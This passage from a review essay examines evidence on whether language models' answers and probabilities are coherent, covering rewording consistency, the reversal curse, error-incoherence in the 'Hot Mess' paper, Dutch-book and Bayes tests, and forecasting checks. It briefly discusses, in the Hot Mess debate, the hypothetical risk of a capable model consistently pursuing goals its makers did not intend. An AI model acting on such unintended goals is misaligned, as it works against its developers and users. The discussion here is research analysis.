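Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options and gets a share *a* of them right in any wording. Suppose also that its answers to two wordings are independent of each other, and that its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. The two answers match if both are right, with probability a², or if both are wrong in the same way. The probability that both are wrong is (1 − a)², and in a third of those cases they pick the same wrong option. So

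agreement = a² + (1 − a)²/3

The answers agree 33% of the time at 50% accuracy, 52% at 70% accuracy, and 81% at 90% accuracy. The two answers are independent in this model, so none of the increase in agreement is a gain in coherence.

A study can't simply subtract this baseline and treat the rest as coherence, because the formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and guesses at random among four options on the other half. Its accuracy is 62.5%, for which the formula predicts 44% agreement. The actual agreement is 62.5%, because the model always agrees with itself on the first half and agrees a quarter of the time on the second. This is almost 20 points above the baseline, even though the model has no consistent answers to the questions it guesses on.

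The baseline is still useful for asking whether consistency improves faster than accuracy. On GSM8K without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 got 63% of the original wordings right and 60% right by majority. Two unrelated sets of grades with those scores would differ on 47% of questions. The actual mismatch rate was 18%, or 37% of that baseline. The largest model scored 94% and 92%, which gives a baseline of 12.5%, and its mismatch rate was 4.1%, or 33% of the baseline. So although the mismatch rate fell by more than three quarters as the model became about 50 times larger, higher accuracy would produce nearly all of that fall. On TruthfulQA, the mismatch rate was 37% of the baseline for the smallest model and 26% for the largest. Consistency therefore did improve relative to the baseline, though this could come from a sharper division between questions the model can answer and questions it can't.

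A better test is to take the questions a model gets wrong in two wordings and measure how often the two wrong answers match. A model with a steady false belief will make the same mistake in every wording, while a model that is guessing will make different ones. The match rate is therefore evidence about the model's beliefs that its accuracy doesn't provide.

Faghih and colleagues do not report this share, but it can be calculated from their averages for the mathematics benchmarks. They give the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different results, counted in two ways. One count compares only the grades, and the other also treats two different wrong numbers as different results. The gap between the counts is therefore the probability that both answers are wrong and different. For the smallest Qwen3 on GSM8K, the counts are 23% and 42%, so the gap is 19%. The model's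 average accuracy is 58.3%, so an answer is wrong 41.7% of the time. Subtracting half of the 23%, which is the probability that this answer is wrong and the other is right, gives a 30% probability that both are wrong. When both answers were wrong, they therefore differed in about 63% of cases and matched in about 37%.

The same calculation gives 52% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 64% for the 4-billion model, and about 70% for the three largest. Because the published averages are rounded, the largest model's figure could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%, but even 53% is well above the smallest model's figure. On MATH-500, which has fewer questions, the share rises unevenly from 53% to 69%.

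This is the best evidence in these studies that larger models become more consistent as well as more accurate, but it has two weaknesses. First, large and small models get different questions wrong. A small model makes arithmetic slips on easy problems, which naturally vary, while a large model's remaining errors may come from misreading a problem the same way each time. Second, a large model that keeps giving the same "wrong" answer could be right and the answer key mistaken. Researchers could address both problems by checking the answer keys by hand, then comparing the models only on questions that all of them get wrong.

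Consistency can also change while accuracy stays the same. Atlas normally searches Wikipedia separately for each wording of a question and may find different passages. When Hagström and colleagues reused the passages found for one wording with all the others, its consistency rose from 74% to 79% while its accuracy stayed at 80%. When they used the same random passages for every wording, consistency fell to 58% and accuracy to 42%, so the gain depended on the passages being relevant as well as the same. Size had a much smaller effect at equal accuracy. The two largest LLaMA models were both 75% accurate, and their consistency was 70% and 71%.

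### Related questions and the reversal curse

A model can answer every wording of a question the same way and still fail on a different question whose answer follows from what it knows. Someone who knows that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often fail to make this inference.

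Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on sentences about invented people, each with a description such as being the director of a film that doesn't exist. The name always came before the description for one set of 30 people, and after it for another set. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings so that the model would learn the fact and not just one sentence.

When the test question followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters answered correctly 97% of the time if the description came before the name, and 50% of the time if the name came first. When the question reversed the order, its accuracy was close to zero in both cases. Given the description, a model trained on sentences with the name first also assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

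Larger models did no better. Berglund and colleagues found the same result across several sizes of GPT-3 and in Meta's LLaMA. The models' answers to the forward questions show that they had learned the facts, so low accuracy doesn't explain the failure. In this case, increasing scale within the range available in 2023 did not make a model's knowledge coherent.

A similar gap appeared in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but could name the famous child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not control GPT-4's training data. Few texts mention Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, before they mention him. A chatbot may also decline to discuss people who seem to be private individuals.

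Models seem to have trouble reversing a fact because they are trained to predict each word from the words before it. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of" makes the film's title more probable after the name. It does nothing to make the name more probable after the title, so a model can reach a low loss on this text without representing the fact in a form that works both ways. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimated how much individual training passages affect a model's outputs. A passage's influence fell to nearly zero when it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order.

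Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, found the same limitation in models they trained from scratch on invented biographies. The models could recall a person's details almost perfectly but could hardly ever identify the person from those details, even with enough parameters and training. This rules out the explanation that Berglund and colleagues' models failed because they learned the new facts after pre-training.

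Changing the order in which models predict text helps them answer reversed questions. Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, which made them far better at reversed questions. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built a model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Given a line of a famous poem, it was better at producing the previous line than GPT-4o, a much more capable model overall.

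Models also reverse facts easily when the fact is in the prompt. A model that reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can say who directed the film. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) used this ability to improve training. A model drew inferences from facts in its prompt, the researchers added those inferences to the training text, and the trained model then handled reversals better. This resembles the self-training of Betz and Richardson, in which models became more coherent by learning from text they had written.

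A smaller gap between the two directions in a newer model would not show that it has overcome the reversal curse, because larger training sets contain more facts in both orders, and a model trained on both doesn't have to infer either. Experiments can separate inference from memory only by using invented facts, or facts known to appear in one order. The reversal curse is also more a gap in a model's knowledge than a contradiction in its beliefs, since failing to name the director of the film is different from denying that it was Daphne Barrington. Other tests on related questions look for outright conflict, such as forecasts that break the rules of probability or models that reject examples they generated.

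### Repeated attempts at the same question

Models also give inconsistent answers when the question doesn't change. Most chatbots pick each token at random according to its probability, so two attempts at one question may follow different lines of reasoning and reach different answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error comes from this variation. A powerful model could fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they wanted to know, for safety reasons, which becomes more likely as models improve.

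They borrowed a method from statistics that splits a predictor's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the truth and the model's average answer over many attempts, and variance is how far the individual attempts scatter around that average:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance. To get it for a whole test, they add up the variance over all questions and divide by the total error:

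error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means its average answer is right and all its mistakes come from variation between its answers. Statisticians usually measure the variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and asked it each question at least 30 times, and on multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

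Two models with equal error can differ greatly in how consistent their answers are. Suppose each takes a test with four options per question and gets 80% of its answers right. Model A always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Model B answers each question correctly in 80% of its attempts and spreads the other 20% evenly over the three wrong options. If each answer is written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and error is the squared distance from the right answer, then a wrong answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Both models therefore have an average error of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

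Model A has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B's average answer is 0.8 for the right option and 0.067 for each wrong one. Its squared bias is 0.2² + 3 × 0.067², or about 0.053. Subtracting that from its total error of 0.4 leaves a variance of 0.347, so its error-incoherence is 0.347/0.4, or 87%. A majority vote over many attempts would fix nearly all of Model B's mistakes and none of Model A's.

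Error-incoherence measures variation between attempts, so it can't detect a contradiction between beliefs. A model might believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and also that the Australian parliament sits in the capital, Canberra. If it gave those answers every time, its error-incoherence would be 0. A model that has to guess a birthday it has never seen can have perfectly coherent credences, but it will name a different date on most attempts, and by the same squared measure its error-incoherence will be 50%. To reduce this effect, Hägele and colleagues had OpenAI's and Anthropic's models state a probability for each option, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing. The variance in those results comes from probabilities that changed between attempts, which is closer to a change of belief.

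### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rises with the length of the model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length, and error-incoherence was higher on the questions with longer reasoning in every case. On the science questions, the relation was almost identical for every size of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate.

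Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger allowance lets a model find and correct its mistakes.

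The effect of size depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared all the Qwen3 sizes on each group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest group, although the trend there was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank with size, but on hard questions bias shrank faster. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a larger one has 0.1 and 0.2, the larger model has less than half the error but an error-incoherence of 67% rather than 50%. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not on the general-knowledge test.

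Accuracy affects this ratio too, in a way that could produce the rise by itself. For a model like Model B, which has the same chance of being right on every question, the error is 2(1 − a) and the squared bias is (4/3)(1 − a)², where *a* is its accuracy. Dividing one by the other gives

error-incoherence = 1 − (2/3)(1 − a)

Variance makes up 67% of such a model's error at 50% accuracy and 93% at 90%, so its share grows as the model improves, even if the way it answers hasn't changed. A rise in error-incoherence with size on hard questions is therefore weak evidence that larger models have become more erratic. The fall on easy questions is stronger evidence of a change, because higher accuracy alone would have raised error-incoherence. It means that the errors a large model still makes there are mostly ones it repeats, which fits the rise in agreement among wrong answers on GSM8K. The formula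 also doesn't explain why error-incoherence was higher where reasoning was longer, since accuracy was lower there and the formula would predict less error-incoherence.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and compared groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change, as theory predicts. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging six attempts cuts the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 75% to 33%. An agent that sends emails or deletes files usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

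### Objections and replies

The first objections were to the measure's name. The conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called the ratio "incoherence", and RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that readers would take this to mean that a model behaves without a consistent aim. The measure would rate a nearly perfect model as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, and a broken model as coherent if it gave the same output to every input. One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused confusion and that consistency of errors across samples would be a better description. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The senior author, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written hastily and have since corrected.

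RobertM also disputed the summary of the results on size, pointing out that error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models grew in most experiments. In Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a clear rise. In one of those two settings, people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. In the other, the researchers trained tiny networks, of at most 5 million parameters, to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. Neither setting tested a language model on questions. The Qwen3 results, which come closest to testing how scale affects a language model's answers, are mixed. The evidence does fit Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious claim that greater capability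 does not reliably reduce error-incoherence on a fixed task.

They also disagreed about what the ratio implies for safety. RobertM argued that a tiny error consisting mostly of variance is no evidence about whether a model will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such an error would be good news, because any unintended goal would differ from one attempt to the next. He excluded from this claim goals that developers had trained into the model by mistake.

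The finding on reasoning length has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. If so, long attempts at a question would produce more varied answers whichever model made them, and the finding would reflect the questions rather than the models. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. One test would be whether unrelated models, reasoning at similar length, spread their answers over the same options on the same questions.

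A further post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the basic result but argues that the ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The same problem arises for beliefs. A model's answers may vary because it has no opinion on a question, or because it has one and loses track of it during long reasoning. Asking for its credence before it reasons would help distinguish the two, since only in the second case should that credence favour one answer and stay the same across attempts.

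## Whether stated and implied probabilities obey probability theory

Probabilities allow stricter tests of coherence than yes-or-no answers, because probability theory fixes exact relations between credences in related statements. Most tests use one of four rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Credences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% for passing an exam and 50% for failing it |
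| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) | 30% for a strike and 40% for a strike that closes the airport |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 90% for a late train if it snows, 70% if it doesn't, and 50% overall |
| Bayes' theorem | P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B) | 90% for a disease after a positive test, when 1% of people have the disease and the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy (the right figure is 9%) |

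### Why incoherent credences can lose money

A forecaster who gives rain a credence of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the forecaster also gives 0.6 to "it will not rain", an opponent can sell them a ticket on each outcome for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the opponent makes 20 cents whether or not it rains. If the two credences add up to 0.8 instead, the opponent can buy both tickets for 80 cents and again make 20 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an opponent can construct a Dutch book against a set of credences exactly when the set is incoherent.

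Language models rarely bet, and a model could refuse to, so the argument doesn't show that an incoherent model will lose money. But a program that acts on such a model's probabilities has a similar weakness, because its decision may depend on whether the programmer asked the model for the chance of success or the chance of failure.

Researchers can also use the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in units of the stock's usual daily variation), 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. An opponent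 can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of one on the wide range. The payouts always cancel, and the opponent keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 per dollar of tickets traded.

The guaranteed profit equals the smallest amount by which a model's credences would have to change, counting only the largest change to any one of them, to become coherent. Here, raising both narrow credences by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes the set coherent, and changing each by less than 0.011 would not.

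Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but such small differences in accuracy can't easily explain such large differences in coherence. Incoherence may instead cause some of the differences in accuracy, since moving a credence 0.2 away from the true probability adds 0.04 to its expected squared error, about twice the gap between the best and worst Brier scores.

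Andrews and Sarkar also traced the sources of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same probability in all five repeats of a question 95% of the time, so chance variation explained only a small part of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect. Telling the model that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" raised the profit by up to ten times. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. This suggests that it could produce a coherent set of credences but did not keep to the same set across conversations. These models come from many developers, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size.

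### Updating on evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models of different sizes within five open families, using only base models. They asked whether a model revises its credences as Bayes' theorem requires when it reads new evidence. For two competing statements, the theorem says that

ratio of credences after the evidence = ratio before × how much better the first statement predicts the evidence

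They computed all three quantities from token probabilities. To get the starting ratio, they gave the model "My favourite author is" and compared the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as continuations. To measure how well each name predicts the evidence, they completed the sentence with that name, added "I prefer reading", and took the probability of "social observers". To get the updated ratio, they put "I prefer reading social observers" before "My favourite author is" and compared the probabilities of the two names again.

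Suppose a model initially gives Shakespeare twice the probability of Austen, and "social observers" is four times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. After reading that phrase, the model should give Austen twice the probability of Shakespeare. The expected update in log odds is ln 4, or 1.39. If the model instead gives the two names equal probability, its actual update is ln 2, or 0.69, half of what Bayes' theorem requires.

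The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and actual updates over 6,460 such comparisons. The slope of the line relating them shows how large the updates are, and would be 1 for a perfect reasoner.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
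| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

*Smaller and larger models of each family, from Imran and colleagues.*

Across all the models Imran and colleagues tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Every model updated too little, and the largest in the table updated about half as much as it should have. They don't know why, but the shortfall was greater when the evidence was itself improbable text.

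Better knowledge could produce much of this trend. The expected and actual updates both depend on how strongly the model associates Austen with social observation. A small model that knows little about Austen will estimate that association badly, and two bad estimates correlate weakly. As a model learns more about novelists, both estimates improve and the correlation rises, even if the model still updates in the same way. The scoring-rule argument also implies this, since a model that predicts text better comes closer to real frequencies.

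The study covers only base models of up to about 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. It also didn't test a network with random parameters, which would have shown the score a model gets without any learning. Token probabilities alone don't show whether a model would act on these credences.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that GPT-4's forecasts were almost no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than those of the less capable GPT-3.5. They asked both models to forecast uncertain events, using 51 sets of four questions to check consistency with the theorem. One set covered the chance that the Republicans would win the 2024 presidential election, the chance that they would win the popular vote, and the chance of each given the other. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called scores above 0.2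 strong violations.

| Rule | GPT-3.5, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same forecast for a reworded question | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady trends, such as sprint records that never get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 strongly violated Bayes' theorem in 35 sets of questions and GPT-4 in 30. When they made the models' answers more random, GPT-4 did worse, with strong violations in 38 sets compared with 33 for GPT-3.5.

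The Bayes test was also much stricter than the others. It compares two products that should be equal, P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B), and takes the square root of the gap between them. A gap of only 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, whereas a complement violation counts as strong only if the two credences sum to more than 0.2 above or below 1. Rounding alone can produce a strong Bayes violation. Credences of 0.524, 0.774, 0.476 and 0.852, in that order, satisfy Bayes' theorem, since both products are about 0.406. Rounded to the nearest 5%, as both models often rounded theirs, they give products of 0.375 and 0.425, which count as a strong violation. Fluri and colleagues considered rounding too small an effect to matter, which seems right for the complement rule but doubtful for the Bayes test.

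Imran and colleagues object to any test that measures the size of the error, because a model can keep the error small by being vague. A model that gives 50% to everything passes the Bayes test perfectly, since both sides of the equation equal 0.5 × 0.5, while a model with more definite opinions can make larger errors. They argue that a correlation is fairer. They also reject the reversal curse as an explanation, because results on their own test, which uses the same pairs of statements in both directions, still improved with model size.

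However, a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1, so the slopes matter as much as the correlation coefficients. The two studies also may not conflict, because one read token probabilities from base models, while the other asked assistants to reason and then write down a forecast. Two models of undisclosed size and with different post-training can't establish a trend with scale.

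The same paper also tests whether extra computation improves coherence in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. The engine scores a position from −1 (lost) to 1 (won), and its score shouldn't change much after its recommended move is played. With eight times as much search, large changes became between 3 and 6.6 times rarer but still occurred, so strong play did not guarantee consistent judgements.

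### Does coherence predict good forecasts?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasts by models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1 followed ten consistency rules. They took questions from forecasting websites and from news articles about events after the models' training, and had GPT-4o write logically related versions, such as the negation of a question or the conjunction of two. They put each version to a model separately and calculated the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. A model failed a check if its probabilities were at least as exploitable as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the website questions and 56% of the rewording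 checks.

Models that broke the rules less often generally forecast better, but violations of some rules were much more predictive than others. Violations of P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The corresponding correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for the complement rule, and 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules together. Scores on a general-knowledge exam, used as a rough measure of capability, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Coherence therefore predicted forecasting skill slightly better than the exam scores did, though with so few models the difference could be chance.

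A forecaster who always answers 50% helps explain the differences between the rules. Under Paleka and colleagues' formulas, this forecaster passes seven of the ten checks, including the complement rule. The three it fails include both rules that multiply conditional probabilities, and violations of these three correlate most strongly with bad forecasts on the news questions. To pass them, a model has to adjust its probabilities to the content of the questions.

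Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts break a targeted rule of probability less often, but this didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules. Their forecaster asked the model several related questions, found the coherent credences that an opponent would use to exploit its answers, and reported those instead. In an earlier experiment, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. Its strong violations of the complement rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its strong violations of Bayes' theorem rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

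### Credences that depend on a hidden cause

The law of total probability is harder for a model to follow when it has to work out an intermediate fact itself. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this in seven recent models. The test is relevant to Scientist AI, a proposal for safer AI from the research organisation LawZero. Scientist AI would predict without pursuing goals, and would sometimes answer a question by averaging over possible explanations. If that average differed from its direct answer, the result would depend on which method it used.

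In one kind of question, several news sources report on whether a factory will close, and the model sees how often each was right in the past. From this it must infer whether a source is careful or careless. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a newspaper is careful, 0.9 that the factory will close if it is careful, and 0.5 if it is careless. Together, these imply

P(closure) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

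If the model answers 0.65 when asked directly, its credences conflict. Potash measures the conflict in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. The direct answer has log-odds of 0.62 and the implied answer has 1.27, so the residual (direct minus implied) is about −0.65.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one to fit another. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate noise from consistent conflict. If the residuals for one question are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable but has no consistent conflict, and averaging its answers would help. If they are +0.3 each time, its judgements conflict regardless of wording.

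| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent part | Error against the truth | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
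| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

*From Potash, in log-odds. The persistent part comes from a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average.*

The two most coherent models differed from their implied answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average residual, but most of GLM's was noise, while Gemini's persisted across wordings. The persistent part was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it was small for GPT. These estimates come from only 83 cases, so the uncertainty is large.

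All the models were nearly perfect when the question supplied every number and needed only a short calculation. Conflicts grew when the question used words such as "usually" and had several linked parts. On the hardest kind of question, the average residual reached 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

The closest comparison of model sizes here is between Anthropic's two models, because Haiku is the company's small, fast model. From Haiku to Opus, the average residual fell by about two thirds, while the error against the truth fell by only about a quarter. Opus therefore seems to improve on more than accuracy, but two things complicate the comparison. Part of the error would remain even if a model were perfectly coherent, because it can reasonably take "usually" to mean a different number from the one Potash used to generate the question. The two models also differ in training, not only in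 size.

Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, although this compares different companies' models at different settings. A fairer comparison is between the three wordings of one question within each model. The wording that drew the longest reasoning did not give the smallest residual in any of the seven models. Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more variable errors, but they measured variation across repeated answers to one question, whereas Potash measured whether answers to different questions fit together.

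Within every model, larger residuals came with larger errors (rank correlation 0.40 to 0.62). Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those below 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of one quantity are 0.65 apart, their errors must add up to at least 0.65. The residual is a useful warning when the true answer is unknown, but it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the two estimates conflicted, the implied answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek.

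A residual of zero does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose that 0.78 is the correct probability that the factory will close, and that another model gives the newspaper a 0.2 chance of being careful, with a 0.3 chance of closure if it is careful and 0.1 if it is careless. These imply a probability of closure of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the model also answers 0.14 when asked directly, its credences are coherent and no one could construct a Dutch book against them. But its answer is about 3.1 log-odds from the correct probability, almost five times the incoherent model's distance of 0.65. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

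### Passing one test and failing another

Coherence does not improve at the same rate for every rule. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models in English on the conjunction rule and on whether their probabilities moved steadily in one direction as the evidence for or against an outcome grew stronger over four steps.

| Model | Conjunction violations | Reversals as evidence grew stronger |
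|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The models made almost no errors on conjunctions, but all of them reversed direction in about 30% of comparisons. Opus, Anthropic's largest model of the five, did no better than Haiku, its smallest. Three of the models had similar results in ten languages.

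Unlike the conjunction rule, the evidence test depends on the test writers' judgement of which evidence is stronger. If the five models reversed direction on the same questions, the questions could be flawed, whereas reversals on different questions are more likely to be the models' errors.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested the complement rule on a larger group of 16 models. They described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The average sum ranged from 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 117% for GLM-4.7-flash, and exceeded 100% for 14 models. They call a sum above 100% optimism, but the sum is the same whichever outcome counts as good, so a high sum could also come from a tendency to overestimate whatever outcome the question mentions. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave the good outcomes 57% on average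 and the bad ones 56%.

They also compared base models with their post-trained versions, which gives some evidence about the effect of size. In the post-trained Qwen3 models, the average sum was 79% at 1.7 billion parameters, 85% at 4 billion, 102% at 8 billion and 100% at 14 billion, so the larger models came much closer to the required 100%. The post-trained Llama models showed no such trend, with sums of 107% at 1 billion, 119% at 3 billion, 122% at 8 billion and 112% at 70 billion. Post-training raised the largest Llama's sum from 97% to 112% and lowered the largest Qwen3's from 116% to 100%. An average near 100% can result from sums that are too high and too low cancelling out, and the larger Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Even so, how a developer post-trains a model appears to affect how closely it follows this rule at least as much as size does.

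A small average error on one rule can also hide a failure on another. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct, and asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. Jev came close to satisfying the complement rule, with the sum of its probabilities that a label did and did not apply differing from 1 by 0.064 on average. But its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

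Both results come mostly from one bias. The probabilities of the three labels should average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. The complement test includes that excess once, and the sum of the three labels includes it three times, which makes the sum 0.14 too high. In another test, Li and colleagues added the probability of one label to the probability that one of the other two applies. Jev rated the second probability about 0.043 too low, so the two errors nearly cancelled and the average sum was 1.004.

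Researchers compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model, and measured Qwen's credences in two ways. When they used token probabilities, Qwen's credences violated the complement rule by 0.293 on average, mostly because its credences in a statement and its negation added up to less than 1. In 196 of 480 cases, it answered "no" to both. When Qwen stated its probabilities instead, the average violation was 0.122, and its credences tended to add up to more than 1. Part of a model's incoherence therefore depends on how researchers measure its beliefs, and the same may be true of credences that a probe reads from its activations.

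A system that gave 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every denial of a label would pass all of these tests without reading the text. To rule this out, Li and colleagues checked how often the label with the highest probability was correct. It was correct for 64% of the items for Jev and 56% for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with about a third for guessing.

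## Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model whose probabilities obey every rule of probability can still be far too sure of its answers. Researchers test for this by asking it questions with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. Larger models do better on most of these tests. But a model that gives every answer 90% confidence will also look better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards 90%. As with counts of contradictions, a better score may therefore reflect only greater accuracy.

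### Three scores for confidence

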